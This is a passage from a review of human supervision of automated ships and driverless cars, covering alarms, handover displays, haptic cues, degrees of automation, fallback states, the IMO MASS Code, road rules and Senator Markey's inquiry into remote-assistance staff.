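Following an aid more often improves results when the aid is usually right, but a supervisor's job is to catch its mistakes. Suppose an aid is right in 95 of 100 encounters and an unaided officer in 85. An officer who always follows the aid makes 5 errors instead of 15, but fails in every encounter where the aid needed correcting. Experimenters should report those encounters separately, because the average score can rise even as supervision gets worse.

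In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) collected 66 complete responses from seafarers and nautical students. Respondents judged still images of ships meeting, and an AI assistant then showed them its recommended action and how much the ship's speed and rudder had influenced it. They found the output easy to understand but seldom changed their decision. Some feared that junior officers would stop judging traffic for themselves, or that faulty sensors would cause the assistant to make bad recommendations.

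The respondents had little reason to change their decisions, because the assistant was always correct and their own judgements generally agreed with the expected answers. Their reluctance to change is therefore not evidence that the explanations failed. To test whether explanations produce deserved trust, researchers would need an assistant that is sometimes wrong, so they could see whether people reject its bad advice.

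The experiments suggest giving operators each part of an explanation when they can use it. Training can cover what information the system uses and where it fails, as Pharmer and colleagues' instructions did, and this takes no time during an emergency. The screen can continuously show the plan and the detected ships, which the operator needs to spot an error. It can show the detailed reasoning when the operator asks for it.

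*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies and proposes software that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts what it explains, and when. This might give the operator less to read at busy moments. But a display that changes by itself also gives the operator another mode to keep track of, and an operator who does not see an expected warning could not easily tell whether the danger had passed or the software had only removed the explanation.

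### Alarms that bring the operator back

An operator who is watching another ship needs an alarm before any of these displays can help. As an example of the problem, Porathe describes the cruise ship Viking Sky, which lost power in a storm off Norway on 23 March 2019 with 1,373 people on board. Between five and nine that morning, the ship's diesel generators had raised 18 alarms for low lubricating oil levels. Each cleared within seconds after the crew acknowledged it.

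The next alarm came at 13:37, when the ship was in waves of up to 15 metres. The generators shut down automatically because of low oil pressure, and at 13:58 the ship lost all power and began drifting towards the rocks. The engineers restored some power after about half an hour, when the ship was about one ship's length from grounding.

A crew that sees eighteen alarms clear by themselves comes to believe that the alarm does not matter. A single message giving the number of alarms and the engines they came from would have pointed to a shared cause, and the crew might then have topped up the oil in calmer water. This is easier to see in hindsight. A system that groups alarms can also group unrelated ones, so designers should let the operator open the group and see each alarm.

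Porathe objects mainly to the automatic shutdown, which protected the engines without giving anyone a chance to decide whether the ship could do without them. He suggests a button to defer it. To use that button well, an engineer would need to know why the designers chose that pressure limit and how long an engine might run below it. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, observed that operators are seldom told such reasons. Often the only record is in the minutes of old project meetings, and the person who knew has moved to another job. Rasmussen and Goodstein proposed collecting the reasons in a system that operators could consult.

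For remote operation centres, Porathe has sketched a "quickly getting into the loop" display, which appears with an alarm and shows only the essentials. In his example, another ship that should give way is approaching on the port bow. An icon shows that ship as it would look from the bridge. Other parts of the screen show the weather, the collision rule the automation is applying, the manoeuvre it proposes and alternatives the operator can select with a click. A shrinking red disc shows how much time remains before the automation acts by itself.

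The countdown shows operators whether they have time to look at the radar and what will happen if they do nothing. It may also encourage them to wait and let the automation decide, much like the passivity that Madsen and colleagues noticed. Porathe acknowledges that the automation can select the essential information only if it has interpreted the situation correctly. When the software cannot identify the cause of an alarm, a safer screen would show that the cause is unknown and put the raw radar and video first.

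Porathe also wants the automation to track how soon the operator can respond, so that it never hands the ship to an unprepared person. He proposes "operator readiness levels", each with a maximum response time. An operator following one ship closely might be ready in seconds, while one busy with several others might need minutes. If the automation predicts that it will need help in two minutes but the operator's level allows six, it should slow down or begin a safe manoeuvre without waiting.

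When operators take over, they may have too little recent practice to steer by hand. Porathe thinks it may be safer for them to set a heading and speed or drag a waypoint, and let the ship's systems steer. For emergencies, he suggests a joystick with a button on top that suspends the automation. The operator would take control and steer with the same hand, which would make the Manawanui crew's error harder to repeat. An accidental press would also transfer control, so the change should be obvious and easy to cancel.

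Porathe proposed all of these alarm and handover ideas in a concept paper and did not test them. Results from the Shore Control Lab support part of the approach, since operators there performed worse without decision support and with less time. But the results do not show that a countdown or an icon is the right form of support.

### Cues by touch

Remote operators rely heavily on their eyes, and a signal on the skin can reach someone who is looking at the wrong screen. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, with 18 students and researchers who monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. Each wore a vest with 40 small vibrating motors. About ten seconds into each trial, a tone sounded and up to three other vehicles approached. A vibration on the back gave each vehicle's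 horizontal direction. For the drone, a second vibration on the chest or abdomen signalled a hazard above or below.

Everyone worked with the camera views alone, with the vest alone and the screens off, and with both. After each trial, they rated their own awareness and workload. Higher numbers in the table mean greater awareness or a higher workload.

| Average rating | Cameras only | Vest only | Both |
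|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

People felt more aware with the vest than with the cameras, even when the screens were blank. They felt they understood the situation better with both than with either alone. Workload did not differ significantly between the three conditions. However, the researchers calculated that the study had only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they observed, so it cannot rule out a modest increase.

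The awareness ratings should be interpreted more cautiously. The vest received its information from the simulation, so it never missed a hazard or gave a false alarm, while the cameras in the drone task had no view to the sides. On a real vehicle, the vest could signal only what the sensors had detected. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that such ratings reflect people's confidence more than their knowledge. Participants also reported how many hazards there were and where they came from, but the study's outcome measures were the ratings.

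The experiment supports using touch to convey the direction of a danger the automation has already detected. It did not test whether a vibration would rouse a bored operator in the fourth hour of a shift, because in every trial a hazard appeared within seconds and a tone announced it. For ships, a vest or vibrating chair is still only a proposal. It might help warn of a vessel approaching from astern, which an operator watching the view ahead could easily miss.

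### Displays and prompts that tolerate errors

Rasmussen and Vicente (1989), in *Coping with human errors through system design*, argued that training and interface design cannot remove all errors, because some come from the way people learn and adapt. They wanted designers to concentrate on limiting the effects of errors and helping people recover from them.

To recover from an error, operators need to see the consequences of their actions. Before an operator confirms a new course, the screen can draw the resulting track and mark where it crosses shallow water. Afterwards, it can compare what the operator ordered with what the ship is doing. When the officer on the Manawanui ordered full power astern, a large arrow showing that the thrust was directed ahead would have contradicted his belief that it was acting to stop the ship. Rasmussen and Goodstein noted that the information people need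 to carry out a procedure is typically not enough to detect their own errors in it. For example, a procedure may only require the operator to switch to hand control, but the operator also needs to see that the rudder now follows the wheel.

Some mistakes are easier to undo than others. Software can restore a deleted waypoint at once, but a ship that turns by mistake at 16 knots travels about 250 metres in the 30 seconds that its operator might need to notice. For actions that are hard to reverse, a designer can require a second step or show the most important fact beside the control. The Watchkeeper's crew might not have cut the engine if the aircraft's altitude had been displayed next to the switch.

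However, extra steps take time, which operators may not have in an emergency like the one the McCain's backup mode was meant for. People also soon learn to click through a confirmation that appears for every action. Designers should therefore reserve confirmations for actions that are dangerous and rarely urgent. For other actions, it is better to make the result obvious and let the operator undo it quickly.

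The same approach can improve the questions that a driverless car sends to a remote agent. The agent in Austin had to answer "Yes" or "No" about a school bus with active signals. A more tolerant prompt would ask separate questions, require the agent to mark the picture as evidence, and offer a third answer, "cannot tell". If the agent chose that answer because the stop arms were not visible, the car would stay where it was and send a longer or clearer video.

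The third answer matters because an agent can be fairly confident that the bus is not loading, but not confident enough to release the car. Suppose that driving past a loading bus does 1,000 times as much harm as waiting another minute. The agent should release the car only if more than 99.9% sure that the bus is not loading. With a yes-or-no prompt, an agent who is 95% sure has to choose between an unsafe "No" and a "Yes" that is probably false.

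This prompt is also a proposal, but a company could test it cheaply with recorded scenes in which something hides the signals. The company should count both confident wrong answers and unnecessary uses of "cannot tell", since agents may choose that answer to avoid blame. Each "cannot tell" creates more work. If ten agents are busy 70% of the time and a fifth of their requests come back once, they will be busy 84% of the time, and the average wait will rise from about 2 seconds to about 9. The longer wait is justified for a question about a school bus, but not for one about whether a cabin is clean.

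## Dividing control, staffing and training

Better displays help operators do their job, but designers also decide what that job is. Collision-avoidance software could point out a ferry, predict how close it will pass, recommend a turn or make the turn itself. The more the software does, the less work the officer has in normal conditions, and the harder it may be for the officer to step in when the software fails.

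### Choosing what to automate

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens identified four functions that automation can take over from a person: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Highlighting a ferry on the radar is part of acquiring information, and predicting its closest approach is part of analysing it. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. When choosing an action, for example, the software might list several turns, recommend one, or make a turn unless the ship's officer objects in time.

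Wickens and others later combined 18 experiments to study what people lose as automation does more. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues called the result the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation went with better performance and less workload while it worked, but with poorer situation awareness and worse performance when it failed. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation with the degree of automation was 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance after a failure and −0.29 for situation awareness. The losses are less certain than the gain, because only nine of the experiments measured how well people did the task by hand after a failure, and neither loss would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test.

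The losses seemed most likely when automation chose actions as well as analysing information. On this evidence, letting software predict the ferry's closest approach is fairly safe, but letting it choose the turn is riskier because the officer has less reason to work out the situation.

Whether software should only analyse traffic or also choose the turn depends on how often it fails and how bad the results are. In a hypothetical 10,000 encounters, officers make 20 dangerous errors with the first kind of software and 5 with the second. Each kind also fails 10 times, and officers miss one failure with the first and four with the second. The second therefore has fewer dangerous events, 9 against 21. But if a missed failure does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the second does 50% more harm than the first.

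Few of the 18 experiments resembled a real control room. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested expert operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. The crews ran test procedures on a pressure-relief system by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. More automation did not make them worse at dealing with a valve that failed to close, and their situation awareness scores improved.

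Wickens and colleagues replied that the valve had failed, not the automation. They also objected that the awareness test covered which readings were important, and an operator may know that without knowing the current readings. The study had few crews and did not measure routine performance. However, the operators' own ratings suggested that more automation left them less involved.

The first objection is strong, but the study is still relevant to ships, where a pump can fail while the automation keeps working. Both sides may be right, since more automation could help people cope with a fault in the ship but hinder them when the fault is in the automation itself. In a separate reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that any such rule can predict performance in complex systems, and prefer to derive design principles from observing those systems.

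The evidence on cars is also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies found an unsuitable mental workload with partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

### Keeping the operator active

Designers can leave the operator some of the work, so that the operator has a reason to follow events and stays in practice. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) describes a simulated combat flight in which the computer found and identified the target but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. People responded faster on a monitoring task under this arrangement than when the computer did everything. Their tracking errors were highest with no automation.

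The operator's manual work can be intermittent. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy gave people ten minutes of manual control in the middle of a long automated session, and the participants caught more of the automation's failures afterwards. A ship's officer could steer by hand for ten minutes an hour in open water.

This remedy works only if the task makes the operator use the information they would need in an emergency. Pressing a button every few minutes keeps a person awake but gives them no information about the traffic. Each change back to manual control also creates an opportunity for a mode error, and the Manawanui's crew made one after several such changes. An operator who steered each of six ships for ten minutes an hour would also have no time for anything else.

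### Falling back instead of waiting for rescue

A fallback state removes the need for a fast human response only if the automation detects that it has a problem and the fallback state is safe in that location. Uber's test car in Tempe failed the first condition because its software did not predict a collision until the last moments.

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of driverless vehicles that caused trouble by stopping or by misreading the people around them. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together and blocked narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as their designers intended, but in places where they partly blocked traffic.

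The survey also includes a case from San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but the software had not recognised that she was under the car.

These reports show that designers have to consider the risk a stop poses to other people as well as to the vehicle, and what happens when many vehicles stop for the same reason. The reports cannot show how often stops go wrong or how many crashes stopping prevents. Tandon and colleagues want cars to understand gestures and spoken instructions from police officers, and to accept more guidance from remote staff. Remote guidance could clear a blocked road, but it would again make the car depend on a person answering quickly.

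### Having person and machine check each other

A person and a machine can also catch each other's errors if they tend to make different ones and either can stop the action. However, this causes delays. Suppose a car moves only if both its software and a remote agent approve. If each independently rejects 5% of safe manoeuvres, together they block almost 10%. Because mutual checking causes more stops, it needs a good fallback state to be safe.

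The operator and the software no longer check each other if one defers to the other. In the Austin school-bus case, the remote agent's wrong answer overrode the car's cautious response. An operator can also defer to the software, accepting whatever it recommends. Checking also adds little when both rely on the same camera and it has missed something.

The three remedies suit different jobs. A Level 2 driver has to stay active because the car may fail to detect a hazard. Remote agents who each supervise dozens of driverless taxis cannot follow them all, so the fleet has to rely mainly on fallback states, with mutual checks when an agent intervenes. The operator of a single ferry could use all three.

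### What the IMO code calls for

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), adopted in May 2026, draws on all three remedies. It covers cargo ships on which autonomous or remote operation goes beyond what existing rules can handle. The code mostly sets goals and lets owners propose how to meet them, which leaves some difficult questions to owners and national authorities.

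| Subject | What the code calls for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | They are always able and prepared to take over, with "ample time and sufficient information" | How much time is ample |
| Master | One human master is responsible at any moment, and is on board whenever other people are | Who is liable after an accident |
| Remote operation centre | It has a certificate and a minimum staffing document for each ship, and an approved watchkeeping plan if it runs several | The maximum number of ships per operator |
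| Transfer of control | Only one place has control at a time, and both ship and shore can see which | How displays should show this |
| Fallback | The state is predefined, testable and assessed for risk to people, other ships and the environment | What evidence proves it safe |

Several provisions address errors seen in earlier accidents. The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of that system. Such an override, together with a clear display of who has control, could have helped the crews of the Manawanui and the John S. McCain. A new master ashore should have time to become familiar with the ship and establish situation awareness before taking command.

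The requirement that operators always be prepared is harder to meet. Bainbridge argued that good automation makes people less prepared, and the code's only guidance is that watchkeeping duties should be designed to keep operators attentive. The code's approval process gives authorities a better safeguard. For example, an authority may need to review its approval if a centre assigns a second ship to staff approved to control one.

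A ship that loses its connection to shore should enter a fallback state when necessary, and it should be possible to drop the anchor remotely. Depending on the risk, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state. If these fail, a contingency plan takes over. In IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, Liam Talbot, who co-chairs a group on autonomous ships at a marine engineering institute, calls fallback possibly the most complex part of the MASS Code. He asks what evidence would show that a fallback remains safe, and expects the question to be harder to answer for a harbour tug among crewed ships than for a coastal survey vessel.

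Earlier regulation concentrated on the ship. DNV points out that approval under the code also covers the remote centre, the data link and the people. This is an improvement because an operator's error may begin with a poor link or a thinly staffed shift. However, Neves da Luz notes that the code does not determine legal liability.

### The path to a mandatory code

Governments can choose whether to apply the code. According to *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (IMO, 2026), the IMO will develop a mandatory version in 2028, using what it learns from governments that apply the current one during an "experience-building phase". It expects to adopt the mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

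This schedule may slip. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations thought it unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 target for adoption, which it may revisit. The group ran out of time to discuss how the experience-building phase should work, so the committee postponed that discussion to its session in December 2026.

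During this phase, the IMO will also need enough ships using the code to learn from. In IMarEST's *MASS Code*, Panos Stavrakakis, the group's other co-chair, predicts that "momentum will be slow" because shipping companies are conservative about new technology. If only a few ships use the code by 2028, the IMO will have to write binding rules for emergencies that hardly any remote operators have faced.

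### Standards for shore staff and their centres

The main international standard for seafarers is the 1978 convention on training, certification and watchkeeping, known as STCW. Under the new code, remote operators should be qualified to at least the STCW level. They should also train in remote operation, learn the particular ship, and practise emergencies with any crew on board. A looser clause provides that national authorities "may" consider STCW's training and watchkeeping standards for jobs in a remote centre. The working group discussed that wording and kept it, so countries could set different requirements for the same job.

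National authorities may also count remote work as sea service when an operator renews a certificate. An operator could then stay certified for years without going to sea.

*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes a DNV standard that lists the skills a remote operator needs in communication, navigation, machinery and cargo. A companion document covers schemes for certifying operators. The European Maritime Safety Agency studied the work of remote centres for small container ships, passenger and vehicle ferries, and bulk carriers. This study is to lead to a basic and an advanced curriculum.

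Certifying the centres themselves is less advanced. Researchers have usually analysed the hazards of the ship, and few have considered its communication with the shore. Neurohr and colleagues propose a database of technical and human hazards that a centre could reuse for each ship it takes on. The database, which is only a concept so far, would save work, but an analyst would still have to check how the new ship differs from the previous ones, since operators may carry habits from one ship to another.

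Training also lags behind the technology, according to Kei (2026) in *MASS Momentum*. Kei is a vice president of ABS, an American organisation that certifies ships, so he has a commercial interest in new standards. He says the industry has no common benchmark for evaluating autonomous navigation. Without one, trainers can hardly tell operators how often to expect the system to fail.

### Road rules on supervision

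Road rules vary between countries because international vehicle regulations cover equipment, while national law determines who is responsible. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers the regulations that many countries, but not the United States, use to approve cars.

| Rules | Driver at the wheel | Remote staff | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNECE regulations on driver assistance (No. 171) and automated lane keeping (No. 157) | Driver assistance warns a driver who looks away for about 5 seconds. A Level 3 lane-keeping system normally gives at least 10 seconds' notice before it begins to stop | Not covered | Left to national law |
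| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A "user-in-charge" may stop driving but must respond to a request to take over | A licensed operator oversees vehicles without such a user | The company behind the system answers for how it drives |
| Germany's road traffic law, as amended in 2017 and 2021 | A Level 3 driver may look away but must stay ready to take over | A "technical supervisor" can approve manoeuvres and shut the system down | The vehicle's keeper is liable for damage and must arrange the supervision |
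| California | A Level 2 driver remains responsible, and the law bans devices that defeat driver monitoring | The 2018 rules for driverless testing required a trained remote operator with the right licence | Since July 2026, police can issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law |

Britain protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but only until the time allowed for a takeover runs out. Drivers take much longer to regain awareness than to put their hands back on the wheel, so a short takeover period could make them responsible before they understand the situation. The British government plans to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

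German law requires the vehicle and its supervisor to check each other. The vehicle must assess any manoeuvre the supervisor orders, and if the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, it must refuse and enter a minimal risk condition. This rule guards against the kind of bad advice that the Waymo car accepted in Austin, but only if the software recognises the danger. A 2022 ordinance required supervisors to have an engineering or technical qualification, which prepares them better for diagnosing a faulty vehicle than for judging whether a school bus is loading.

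California has dealt more directly with cars that stop in the wrong place. Emergency services can send an electronic order to keep an area clear, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. The company must also have a telephone line for emergency staff, though Waymo's hotline did not prevent a long wait during the San Francisco power cut.

### Senator Markey's inquiry

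No US federal standard covers the remote staff of driverless cars. On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about these staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven replied, but none would disclose how often its staff intervene, so regulators cannot tell whether the cars are becoming less reliant on remote staff.

The companies were more open about qualifications. Half of Waymo's remote staff work abroad, and they must have a driving licence from the country where they work but don't need an American one. Waymo had told a Senate hearing that it has staff in the Philippines. The other companies' staff all hold American licences, except for a few at Motional whose disabilities prevent them from getting one. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers Waymo's policy a safety risk because road rules differ between countries.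 An American licence shows that someone has learned American road rules, but a company could also teach and test them directly.

The companies also reported different delays in the link between car and staff.

| Company | Usual one-way delay in milliseconds | Worst case in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, American staff | 150 | Not reported |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 | Not reported |
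| Nuro | 200 | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

Waymo argued that network quality matters more than distance. Markey's office replied that, by Waymo's own figures, the delay is longer abroad. Light in an optical fibre takes nearly 60 milliseconds to travel from Manila to San Francisco, so distance could account for about half of the extra 100 milliseconds.

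It is less clear that the extra delay is dangerous. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Another tenth of a second makes little difference when an agent takes several seconds to answer a question about a stationary car, but delay matters much more when the agent is steering. Tesla, which allows its staff to steer remotely as a last resort, gave no figures for its delay.

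All the companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality", even if the agent's information was out of date. Waymo said its system can reject suggestions. Several companies added that if a car cannot reach its staff in time, it will usually pull over. Markey's office objected that a car may need advice to find a safe place to stop, and that the Austin case casts doubt on whether the software would ignore dangerous advice.

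The Austin case is good evidence against that claim, but not against employing staff abroad, because the agent was in Michigan. A rule requiring American staff and a faster link would probably not have prevented the error. A requirement to report interventions and wrong answers would do more, because it would show how often agents err and in which situations.

### Evidence on simulators, manual practice and sea experience

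Lists of required skills do not show which training produces them. Remote centres for ships are too new and too few for accident records to show this either, so most of the evidence comes from related work.

Simulators can give operators practice with failures they rarely meet on the job. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an automatic aid for diagnosing faults. Some students saw the aid make mistakes during training, while others were only told that it might. Those who had seen mistakes checked its advice more thoroughly later, but they were not clearly better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. Training for shore staff should therefore include faults in the automation as well as in the ships, and test whether trainees reject bad advice. The training would also need repeating, because operators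 may stop checking after months of reliable service.

The evidence for manual practice comes mainly from airline pilots, whose hand-flying skills lasted better than their ability to keep track of the flight. Practice ashore should therefore include working out the ship's position and condition from incomplete data, as well as steering. It should use the screens, controls and delays that operators will have in an emergency, because steering a real ship from its bridge gives them sensations they won't have at a desk.

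Experience at sea seems valuable because mariners learn to notice things that instruments do not record, but many of these are sounds and vibrations that operators on shore cannot hear or feel. In the small NTNU ferry experiment, navigators did no better than video game players, but the task was short and involved avoiding boats. Sea experience should matter more when something unfamiliar goes wrong, such as a ship responding strangely to its rudder, which the experiment did not test.

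A better test would give experienced officers and newcomers the same shore training, then compare how they handle routine traffic, unfamiliar faults and misleading data over several months. Until then, requiring qualifications equivalent to a seafarer's is a reasonable precaution, though this requirement will get harder to maintain as more ships operate without crews. While companies still have crewed ships, they could rotate staff between ship and shore. This would keep some sea experience in the shore control centres and teach officers on board what their colleagues ashore can and cannot see.
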